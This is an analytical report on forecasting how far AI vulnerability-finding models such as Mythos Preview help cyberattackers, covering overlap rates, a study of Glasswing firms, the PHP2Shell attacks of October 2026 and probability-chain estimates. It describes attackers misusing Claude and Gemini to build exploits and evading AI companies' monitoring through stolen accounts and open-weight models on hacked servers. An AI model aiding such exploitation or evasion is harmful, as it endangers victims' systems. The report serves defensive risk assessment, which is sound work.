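A less famous case is stronger evidence in some ways. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in how WordPress, a program for running websites, handles reinstallation. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password, and it worked on at least four victims' websites. Anthropic could see Claude working on the exploit, so it didn't have to infer Claude's role from the style of the code. Its account doesn't make clear whether the activist or Claude first noticed the flaw.

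This attacker worked alone and ran the campaign on stolen access to AI models. If the scarcity argument is right, people like this may gain more from such models than states do, because a capable individual who had no zero-days could now get some, while a state that already holds them would add to its supply.

### When two searchers find the same flaw

Overlap is the chance that a flaw one party has found is also found by another within a given time. It depends on whose flaws you start with. Suppose attackers hold 50 zero-days, defenders find 5,000 flaws, and 20 are on both lists. The defenders have found 40% of the attackers' flaws, but the attackers have found only 0.4% of the defenders'. The first figure matters to a state that wants to keep its exploits secret, and the second to anyone who wants to know how many of the defenders' finds attackers already had.

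Before AI bug-hunting, different groups seemed to find few of the same flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. At that rate, outsiders would take nearly 12 years to discover half of it. The method relied on public disclosures, so it would have missed any flaw that another group had found and kept secret.

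There are two reasons to expect more overlap now between the flaws defenders and attackers find. Both sides can run the same models, which may tend to find the same things, as copies of Mythos Preview did. AI also lets defenders search far more code, so they will find a larger share of the flaws attackers know about, even if the two sides search independently.

The 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them also suggest that others find some of the same flaws, but they don't give a rate. Garrity counted 2,736 findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger in September, which would make the share 0.7%, but most of those were still secret, so outsiders couldn't check them for overlap. The share would be about 9% of the 202 findings that Anthropic listed as fixed. Some maintainers may also have removed a flaw by accident while changing the code for another reason.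 Garrity expects maintainers to patch more findings first the longer Anthropic takes to report them, so part of the overlap reflects Anthropic's backlog.

The SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found in 2025 is a more direct example, because Google says that only threat actors had known about it. But Google's threat intelligence staff had given Big Sleep clues that attackers were preparing to use a flaw, so the search wasn't independent. The case shows that an AI system with a good lead could find a flaw that attackers had found first, but we can't infer from it how often that would happen without a lead.

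If overlap is high, a defender's find is good evidence that an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw. But the find is also more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker already holds, once the maker fixes it and users install the fix. If overlap is low, defenders' finds reveal less about the particular flaws attackers have, and fixing what defenders find hurts attackers less. A large count of AI-found bugs can't show which effect is greater, because that depends on how fast the fixes reach users.

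High overlap would also weaken the scarcity argument. If defenders' use of AI raised the yearly rate of discovery from 5.7% to a hypothetical 30%, a state would lose half of its stockpile in about two years. A state with 100 zero-days would have to replace 30 in the first year instead of six. New exploits would be cheaper but would not last as long.

When defenders fix flaws that a state already knew how to exploit, they lower what it could achieve without AI. If the state can find replacements with AI, its uplift (the difference between its results with and without AI) grows. Uplift for states can therefore be high even if they carry out fewer successful attacks than before.

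### The attackers that nobody has caught

Every case in this section is known because somebody caught the attacker, and careless attackers are easier to catch. In 2025 an Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the campaign. Lawfare described the 2025 Claude campaign as "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". It contrasted that campaign with SilkParasite, a suspected China-linked group that used AI to support its operations but not to do the hacking. The security firm Bitdefender described the group in August 2026. An agency that does its AI bug-hunting on its own machines would leave even less evidence.

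A company's view of attacks also depends on its business. An AI company can read the requests that attackers send to its own models, but it may not learn what happened to the victim. It also can't see what attackers do with a rival's model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude in the 2025 campaign. An incident responder sees the damaged network but may never see the attacker's prompts. Neither can easily monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected China-linked group put such models on hacked cloud servers, where no AI company could monitor its requests. Stolen accounts also hide attackers, because the activity appears to come from the account's real owner. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that there was none.

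Selection can also make AI look more important than it is. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 account as the most notable it had found, and warns that they aren't typical. The proportion of attackers who run autonomous agents, for example, would be far higher in these cases than among attackers in general. Reports on AI misuse also leave out attacks that don't involve AI, such as an ordinary break-in with a stolen password.

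The publishers also have commercial interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both announced the move to autonomous attacks and promoted the company's own AI defence product. Anthropic argues that the abilities behind the 2025 attack make Claude crucial for defence. These interests don't make the cases false. A company's admission that attackers misused its own product is more believable than its finding that they used another company's, because the admission works against the company's interests.

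Forecasters can best use the known cases as a minimum. Ten known groups could mean 20 in total if companies catch half of them, or 200 if they catch one in twenty, and no public figure narrows that range. A rise in the number of cases is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more attackers using AI or from AI companies hiring more investigators.

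## Checking the inference against records of real attacks

Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities cover more attacks than AI companies' reports do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one, the security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger one, and both add a flaw when somebody reports a real attack that used it. The catalogues include attacks made without AI, so a forecaster can use them to check whether attacks changed after defenders began finding thousands of flaws.

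The expected change in the records depends on how the help would reach attackers. If attackers use equivalent models to find flaws themselves, the number of zero-days in the catalogues should rise. If they instead exploit flaws that defenders disclose, zero-days should stay level while n-days rise, and the time between a patch and the first attack should shorten. Defenders might also fix flaws before attackers can use them, which would reduce the number of zero-days. These effects can occur together and partly cancel out, so a flat total doesn't prove that nothing changed.

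### Comparing firms with and without Mythos Preview

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used these catalogues to study 13 large firms that got Mythos Preview early: the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, and IBM, which joined in May. Other things also changed in 2026, such as new public models and heavier spending on security, so Mosk compared the change at these firms with the change over the same months at firms without the model. As an invented example, suppose disclosures rose by 140% at the Glasswing firms and by 10% elsewhere. Dividing 2.4 by 1.1 gives about 2.2, so access would have raised disclosures by about 120%. This assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups if nobody had received the model.

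The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and makers of home routers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models in September 2025, so none of them could join the project. They did have Chinese AI models, so the study estimates what Mythos Preview added compared with weaker AI, rather than with no AI. The second group was 26 large firms outside China, including security companies, chipmakers and banks. Mosk ended that comparison in May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, possibly including some of the 26.

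The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of the usual 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, so a long-running difference between the groups is a less likely explanation. Relative to the 26 large firms, the average Glasswing firm's rise was smaller, about 40%, and less certain.

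Mythos Preview probably didn't find all the extra flaws. The firms' own security teams were credited with 32 finds a month per firm, up from about 4, but their finds account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outside researchers, who didn't have the model, roughly tripled.

Mosk then checked how many of the disclosed flaws attackers had used, and how many had public exploit code, which is a working demonstration, usually by a security researcher, that anyone can copy. The table gives the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws in each category before the launch, and the percentage-point change relative to each comparison group. The pre-launch shares differ because the comparison with the large firms starts in January 2024 and the one with the Chinese firms starts in October 2025.

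| Share of disclosed flaws | Before (Chinese comparison) | Change relative to Chinese firms | Before (large-firm comparison) | Change relative to 26 large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | 1.4% | −0.9 | 1.6% | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Exploited within three months | 1.7% | −0.8 (not significant) | 1.9% | −1.2 |
| Already exploited when disclosed | 1.2% | −0.8 | 1.4% | −0.9 |
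| Public exploit code within one month | 2.8% | −1.5 | 2.4% | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Public exploit code within three months | 3.6% | −0.7 (not significant) | 3.1% | +0.9 (not significant) |

### A smaller share without fewer attacks

After the launch, attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed, but the number stayed about the same. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

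An example shows how both can be true. If the firms disclose 400 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of them, the share is 1.6%. If disclosures then rise by two thirds to 667 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share is 1.0%. The share has fallen by more than a third only because more flaws were disclosed, with no drop in the number exploited. Mosk's estimates show a larger fall, of about two thirds, but they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the three-month share, relative to the large firms, is 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which includes the 0.6-point fall in this example.

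Dilution also explains most of the fall in the zero-day share. Companies often learn of a zero-day by catching somebody using it, whereas scanning code usually finds flaws that nobody has been caught using. A large batch of scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. The Glasswing firms had about four zero-days a month, and that number didn't change significantly after the launch. If defenders were finding flaws that attackers already held, the number should eventually fall. Mosk expects a delay because, before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

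The Exploit Prediction Scoring System publicly forecasts whether attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. Its average scores for the Glasswing firms' flaws didn't change, so the new flaws looked about as dangerous as the old ones. This gives little support to the idea that attackers ignored the extra flaws because they were trivial. But Mosk cautions that a new flaw's score comes largely from its category and from any published exploit. A flaw can therefore score high because it resembles ones that attackers have used before, even if nobody ever attacks it.

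Researchers published more exploit code, but attackers didn't use more flaws. Relative to the 26 large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, in line with disclosures. Relative to the Chinese firms, it rose by less than disclosures did. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return. If that is right, it is only partly reassuring, because AI agents that adapt exploits and carry out break-ins would increase that capacity.

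### Why these results don't measure uplift

Mosk compared defenders with and without Mythos Preview, not attackers, who didn't have it at the time. The results therefore concern what happens when defenders find and disclose more flaws. They would be much the same however useful the model might be to attackers.

The method would also miss a general rise in attacks. If AI let attackers exploit twice as many flaws in everybody's products, the counts for the Glasswing firms and the comparison firms would both double, and the comparison would show no effect. The rise would appear only in the uncorrected count, which stayed near 6.5 for the Glasswing firms.

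The study counts exploitation within three months only for flaws published by June, and exploitation within one month for flaws published by August. The weights of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, came out around the end of August. The study therefore ends around when attackers could first have had an equivalent. A forecaster who expected a four-to-seven-month access lag would have predicted little change before then.

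Its numbers are also small. The comparison with the large firms includes only two months of flaws from after the launch, those published in April and May. At 6.5 a month, that is about 13 exploited flaws. With so small a count, chance alone means the true monthly average could be anywhere between about 3.5 and 11. That range excludes a doubling to 13 a month but not a 50% rise to just under 10. Mosk likewise concludes that the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction, and, with only 13 treated firms, calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

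Slow detection especially weakens the comparison with the Chinese firms. For a typical exploited flaw, the first public evidence of an attack appears on the day of disclosure for Glasswing products but about 175 days after disclosure for Chinese products, which are mostly routers and cameras that criminals add to networks of hijacked devices. Within three months of disclosure, the catalogues listed attacks on only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws, against 59 for the Glasswing firms, so two or three late discoveries could noticeably change the Chinese rate.

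### How a fix helps attackers

A flaw found by a defender can help attackers even if they have no model that could have found it. When a software maker releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions and use the changed code to locate the flaw. The attacker still has to work out how to trigger the flaw, write an exploit, and find systems that haven't been updated. Writing the exploit used to take the most skill, and it is now the step where AI helps most, as the results from Mythos Preview on Linux and GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed.

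For an attacker who starts from a patch, the access lag that matters is the one for exploit-writing. A model that is poor at searching a whole operating system for flaws may still be able to exploit a flaw that somebody has pointed out.

Maintainers have patched only a small share of the bugs that defenders found with AI, so attack records up to autumn 2026 cover only a small part of what may eventually be disclosed. Patching the rest would increase the supply of n-days, which are publicly known bugs that attackers can still exploit on systems that haven't been updated.

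Chauvin, a co-author of Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos Preview, argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that AI will help defenders most with finding flaws and attackers most with writing exploits. The argument about finding flaws depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same ones. People have had time to search only a little of the world's software, so attackers have kept nearly every zero-day they found. If AI lets defenders find almost every flaw, attackers will have almost none left. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have already found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed.

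Defenders can still be worse off on the way to that outcome. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each side independently finds 5% of them. Attackers find 50, defenders have also found two or three of those, and attackers can still use about 48. If both sides instead find 75%, attackers find 750 and can use about 188, nearly four times as many. The number doesn't return to 48 until both sides find 95%. But if defenders reach 75% while attackers are still at 5%, attackers can use only 12 or 13. In this invented example, the number of usable flaws depends almost entirely on how long the defenders' head start lasts. Two sides using the same model would probably overlap more than this, which Chauvin counts in defenders' favour. The calculation also treats a flaw as gone once defenders have found it, although attackers can use it until users install the fix.

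Chauvin sees less for defenders to gain from exploits. A working exploit can prove to a maintainer that a report is serious and help an organisation decide which patches to install first, but attackers need exploits for the attack itself. CISA added about 240 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, while about 4,000 of that year's new flaws were rated critical. Chauvin attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time and expects AI to close it, so that attackers would use nearly every flaw they could.

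The gap is probably smaller than that. CISA concentrates on threats to government networks, and its catalogue leaves out most of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck records. In Mosk's data, which combine both catalogues, attackers exploited about 1,600 of the flaws disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026, or roughly 700 for each year of disclosures. That would make the ratio closer to six than 17, although many of those 700 will not have been rated critical. Attackers also leave flaws alone for reasons other than lack of time, since many get in with stolen passwords.

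The main reply to Chauvin is that defenders can patch faster, since even an easily written exploit is nearly worthless if users update quickly enough. The speed required depends on how quickly attackers can write exploits. Suppose half of the remaining users install a fix each week. An attacker who needs four weeks to write an exploit will find about 6% of users still exposed, while one who needs a day will find about 91%. To reduce that to 6% within a day, half of the remaining users would have to update every six hours. Software that updates itself might manage this, but Chauvin points out that many connected devices rarely or never receive updates, and that organisations commonly take weeks to install a fix.

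The evidence on patching speed is mildly encouraging. Although disclosures had doubled, Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing firms had become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users still typically had a fix ready within a day. Software makers therefore kept pace with the extra flaws, but the reply to Chauvin works only if they, and above all their users, become much faster. Mosk didn't observe when users installed the fixes.

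### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The n-day route had a public test in October 2026, when two critical flaws became public in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Either flaw could let an outsider without an account run code on a server. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026) reports that more than 22.6 million exposed installations might be affected.

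The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, also describes them as discovered by AI. But Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of PHP's maintainers had known about at least one of them for two years. In that case, AI bug-hunting drew attention to a flaw that people had already seen and left in place.

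According to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), technical details leaked before the fix was released on 21 October. Amazon later found attempts to use the flaws from as early as 17 October, so the flaws were zero-days for at least four days. Nobody has confirmed that the early attempts worked.

After the patches were released, attempts to exploit the flaws rose quickly, but almost all failed. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Dozens of experts told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026) that most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted attempts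 from 1,187 internet addresses by 25 October and found no sign of mass exploitation.

GreyNoise runs decoy servers that record what attackers do to them. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports about 209,000 attempts by 28 October. Two had succeeded, both from the same address and both against GreyNoise's own deliberately vulnerable machines. By the next day, at least six had succeeded. A break-in on a decoy proves that somebody has a working exploit, but it has no victim.

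Other attackers had already done better. On 26 October Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) described a suspected Chinese campaign against firewalls that run PHP internally. The attacker had built a private exploit for one vendor's product, tested it on a laboratory copy, and combined it with a separate Linux flaw to take full control. According to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), the attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet, cut the list to 240 that suited the exploit and were in chosen countries, and broke into 24 (Dream Research counts 25 servers). The attacker did no more than leave a way back into nearly all of them, and concentrated on machines that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation.

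Most of these break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch, while experts were saying that no attempt had worked. The experts were right about the attacks they could see, but anyone who settled a forecasting question from public reports on 24 October would have wrongly answered that nobody had exploited the flaws.

Low-skill attackers who copied a public exploit and ran it against thousands of servers achieved almost nothing, because a working attack had to fit the version and settings of its target. A group with a laboratory and the skill to tailor the attack succeeded within days. A good enough AI agent might let a low-skill attacker do the same work, but none of these reports describes such a case.

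It is unclear how much AI contributed to the firewall campaign. Dream Research found Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, though the layout and comments of about 40 supporting scripts suggest that AI helped with those. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel told Greig that the attacker appeared to be one already known for breaking into firewalls and similar devices. Such a group would already be skilled and might have managed the attack without AI, perhaps more slowly. The attacker's preparations also began on 8 October, nearly two weeks before the patch. This makes the two-or-three-day figure a less certain measure of how fast somebody can turn a patch into an attack, though setting up servers doesn't prove that the attacker already knew of the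 flaws.

By 30 October, the date of the latest count of successful attacks, Arghire reported that attackers had taken full control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress site. That may change, because in late November Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described a new PHP flaw that reopens the same attack path. Attacks are also often detected late. Among vendors outside the Glasswing firms and the two comparison groups, about a third of the exploited flaws in Mosk's data showed no sign of attack until more than 90 days after disclosure.

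CISA added both PHP flaws to its catalogue on 26 October, where they count as two exploited vulnerabilities however many websites attackers used them to break into. Mosk's steady figure of 6.5 a month has the same limitation, since it would stay the same if attackers hit many more victims with each flaw.

### A steady share of a doubled total

The most recent figures covering all software makers come from VulnCheck. It counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

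A steady share means that the number of exploited flaws has grown as fast as the total. Chauvin gives about 48,000 published vulnerabilities for 2025, and 1.4% of those is about 670. The same share of 100,000 is 1,400. If the extra flaws had raised the total without raising the number exploited, as seems to have happened at the Glasswing firms, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

The two sets of figures can both be right. Mosk's count covers 13 firms with large security teams and flaws published no later than the summer. VulnCheck's covers all developers, including small ones that may be slow to fix flaws, and extends into the months when attackers could download a model close to Mythos Preview. Mosk's results would not show a doubling that occurred among other developers or since August.

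Attackers' use of AI could have caused such a rise, but VulnCheck may also have become better at detecting attacks, or attackers may have had more published flaws to choose from. The figure of 1,400 is also uncertain. It would be too high if VulnCheck's share includes older flaws that attackers first used this year, and too low if it covers only this year's flaws, because attackers have had little time to exploit the most recent ones. Separating these explanations would require monthly counts of exploited flaws by date of disclosure, with n-days counted apart from zero-days.

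## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Attack records can't yet show how much AI has helped attackers, so a forecaster who reads that a defender's AI has found new bugs has to build an estimate from its parts. It helps to choose one attacker, one aim and one period, and then list the steps that would lead from the defender's result to a break-in. The attacker has to get a model equivalent to the defender's, be able to operate it, obtain a working exploit with it, and use that exploit to break in. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also recommends writing out the attacker's steps and stating the assumptions behind them.

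Each of the four steps gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives the attacker's chance of success by this route, and subtracting the baseline gives a first estimate of uplift.

### Two worked chains

Suppose an attacker wants to break into a particular mid-sized company within three months, starting in December 2026. All the numbers in the table are invented.

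| Step | Low-skill attacker | Well-resourced attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gets an equivalent model | 60% | 90% |
| Can operate it | 50% | 95% |
| Obtains an exploit that works on the company's systems | 20% | 60% |
| Turns it into a successful intrusion | 15% | 70% |
| All four steps | 0.9% | 36% |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 30% |
| Difference | 0.6 points | 6 points |

The 50% for a low-skill attacker operating the model is the hardest number to choose. Agents now do most of the work, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that working across a whole attack no longer requires the most technically sophisticated people. But nobody has measured how many beginners can set up an agent and keep it running. The last two numbers are low because an exploit has to fit its target, and most of the people who tried to exploit the PHP flaws couldn't manage that.

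The low-skill attacker is least likely to succeed at the intrusion step. Making that step certain would raise the total from 0.9% to 6%, while making access to a model certain would raise it only to 1.5%. The well-resourced attacker is least likely to succeed at the exploit step, and making it certain would raise the total from 36% to 60%. A headline about better exploit-writing therefore matters more for the well-resourced attacker. If the headline adds 20 percentage points to the exploit step for both attackers, the total rises by 0.9 points for the low-skill attacker and 12 points for the well-resourced one.

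In April 2026, before the access lag had ended, access would have been the weakest link for both. With a 5% chance of access, the well-resourced attacker's total falls to 2%. Subtracting the 30% baseline would give an uplift of −28 points, which makes no sense because an attacker who can't get the model can still use its old methods.

Simple subtraction is correct only if the AI route succeeds wherever the old methods would have. But AI might work only where the old methods fail, in which case the whole 36% would be uplift. The uplift for the well-resourced attacker is therefore between 6 and 36 points, or about 25 if the two routes fail independently. For the low-skill attacker, the range is 0.6 to 0.9 points. So the estimate for a state depends heavily on whether AI gets it into organisations it couldn't already break into, and a bug-hunting headline contains almost no information about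 that.

A question about harm needs more than the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks (N), the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h), with AI and without it, and takes the difference:

Added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h at baseline)

The overall estimate is the sum of the results for each kind of attack considered. Suppose low-skill attackers make 1,000 attempts at baseline and succeed in three. If AI raises their success rate to 0.9% and lets them make 5,000 attempts, they succeed in 45. This fifteenfold increase comes from tripling the success rate and making five times as many attempts. The baseline harm is very uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates and notes that commercial incentives may have inflated many of the security vendors' figures.

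### How far a headline should move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that attackers will gain substantially from AI within a year. A lab then announces that its model has found thousands of flaws. The forecaster thinks such an announcement was 95% likely if attackers are going to gain, and 80% likely if they aren't, so the probability rises to about 34%.

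Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds, attackers gain in 300, and the headline appears in 285 of those. Attackers don't gain in the other 700, and the headline appears in 560 of those. Of the 845 worlds with the headline, attackers gain in 285, or 34%. Seeing the headline therefore raises the estimate by about four points, from 30% to 34%.

Suppose instead that novices succeed at realistic attacks using a model that anyone can get. The forecaster thinks this result was 60% likely if attackers are going to gain and 10% likely if they aren't. It appears in 180 of the 300 worlds where attackers gain and 70 of the 700 where they don't, so the estimate rises to 180 out of 250, or 72%.

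The lab's announcement barely changes the forecaster's estimate, even if the find is a remarkable technical achievement, because defenders gain credit or customers from such finds and would publish them whether or not AI was helping attackers. But if defenders had searched just as hard and found nothing worth announcing, the estimate would have fallen from 30% to about 10%.

The second number in each pair, the chance of seeing the result even if attackers gain nothing, requires the most judgement. If the novices had attacked undefended practice machines, 30% might be fairer than 10%, and the estimate would rise only to 46%. RAND's re-test is even weaker evidence, because an agent solved the challenges without any novices.

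### Google DeepMind's search for the costly steps

In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is AI making the expensive steps of an attack cheap. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They propose tracking the cost of each kind as AI improves, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation.

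Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, such as Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, to find the expensive steps. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total cost. Preparing the malicious code took about 36% of the cost on average, and researching the target about 19%. Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 tasks drawn from the bottlenecks. It solved 11, but that score is now out of date.

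Each step's share of the total cost limits how much cheaper an attack becomes when AI makes that step cheaper. If AI cut the cost of preparing the code by 90%, the whole attack would cost about a third less. But the shares come from very few judgements. At most two experts estimated each attack, and SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The method also doesn't estimate the probability of a break-in. It is most useful for deciding which step of an attack deserves attention.

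Google's current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), bases its cyberattack threshold on uplift: a model reaches the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. However, when Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. A model could therefore cross the threshold even if releasing it would add little risk, so forecasters who cite the threshold should state its baseline.

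### SaferAI's quantitative models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the nonprofit SaferAI multiplies probabilities, much as in the chains above. Each of its nine models covers one kind of attacker, target and attack, and the set ranges from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The models calculate expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of succeeding at each step of the attack, with steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

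Past data supplied most of the baseline figures. No data linked a model's benchmark score to an attacker's success, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate the effect of AI. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to complete one step of an attack on a given target with a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and made new estimates.

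The nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 sets of estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later account, reports that this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts.

The resulting estimates are very wide. In the ransomware scenario, a few extreme outcomes pulled the human experts' mean for damage with AI above more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a forecaster who quoted the median would give a much lower figure. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying these quantities together widens the gap. If three quantities are each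 50% lower, their product is about 88% lower. Overall, the humans' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times Claude's.

For state espionage, the model shows less damage with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Claude's answers mentioned that AI tools might slow such attackers down, but SaferAI also found that Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed the highest values and lowered the average. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI hinders spies.

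SaferAI's "state of the art" dates from October 2025, before Mythos Preview, and SaferAI later wrote that nobody had yet checked the risk models against real incidents. It calls the numbers illustrative, but one finding is useful even if they are inexact. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a machine was a bigger obstacle for the ransomware attacker than moving through the network, and with AI the order reversed. Because the biggest obstacle can change when AI models improve, an analysis of the attack steps based on last year's models needs redoing.

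### Asking for the total directly

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that experts would do better if SaferAI asked them for the total damage instead of using a fixed formula to combine their answers to narrow questions. The commenter said the formula leaves out the possibility that attacks would increase sharply once they became profitable, or that defenders would spend more once they were losing money. The commenter added that if experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, which then hides their uncertainty. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total can't show where the risk comes from, but it conceded that errors in combining the narrow answers might cancel out the benefit.

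Researchers can model a risk, ask experts to estimate it directly, and compare the results. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine and also destroy or encrypt data. They built a model from attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage, and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about the overall risk. Both methods considered a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers spend three months of full-time work to develop the powerful exploits that such worms need. The model gave roughly $1–10 billion of extra expected damage a year from the first major worm. The direct estimates suggested that risk would rise three- to fivefold.

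Halstead and Righetti find that respondents broadly agree on the order of magnitude, which is some protection against a badly built formula. But only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and all of them had an earlier version of the report, which may have made their answers more similar.

These estimates assume that AI has reached that level, so a bug-hunting headline raises the overall risk only by making it more likely that AI has done so. Suppose the chance of a hugely damaging worm this year is 5% without the capability and 15% with it, roughly the tripling that the survey's respondents expected. If a headline raises the probability that AI has the capability from 20% to 40%, the overall chance of such a worm rises from 7% to 9%. The timing is also hard to judge. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti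 now consider both dates conservative given Mythos Preview. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate AI's uplift for a single step of a cyberattack.

### Errors that distort the estimate

Multiplying average probabilities underestimates overall success when the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose half of a group of low-skill attackers are persistent tinkerers with an 80% chance at each of three steps, and the rest have a 10% chance at each. The average at each step is 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives 9%, but about 26% of the group get through, nearly all of them tinkerers. Estimating each step only for the attackers who completed the earlier ones corrects this error. Tinkerers outnumber the others eight to one among those who pass the first step, so the average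 chance at the second step is 72%. SaferAI asks its experts for conditional probabilities of this kind, but it still models the number of attacks and the damage from each as independent, although profitable attacks attract more attackers.

Headlines can depend on each other too. Treating ten announcements like the one above as independent evidence would raise the 30% estimate to about 70%, almost as far as the novice result did. If all ten come from the same model, the first contains most of the information, because a model that can find flaws in one large codebase will probably find them in another. The surge that Epoch AI charted across 21 organisations coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, so it is much closer to one observation than to 21. A find by a different model, or by people with much less money, would add more information.

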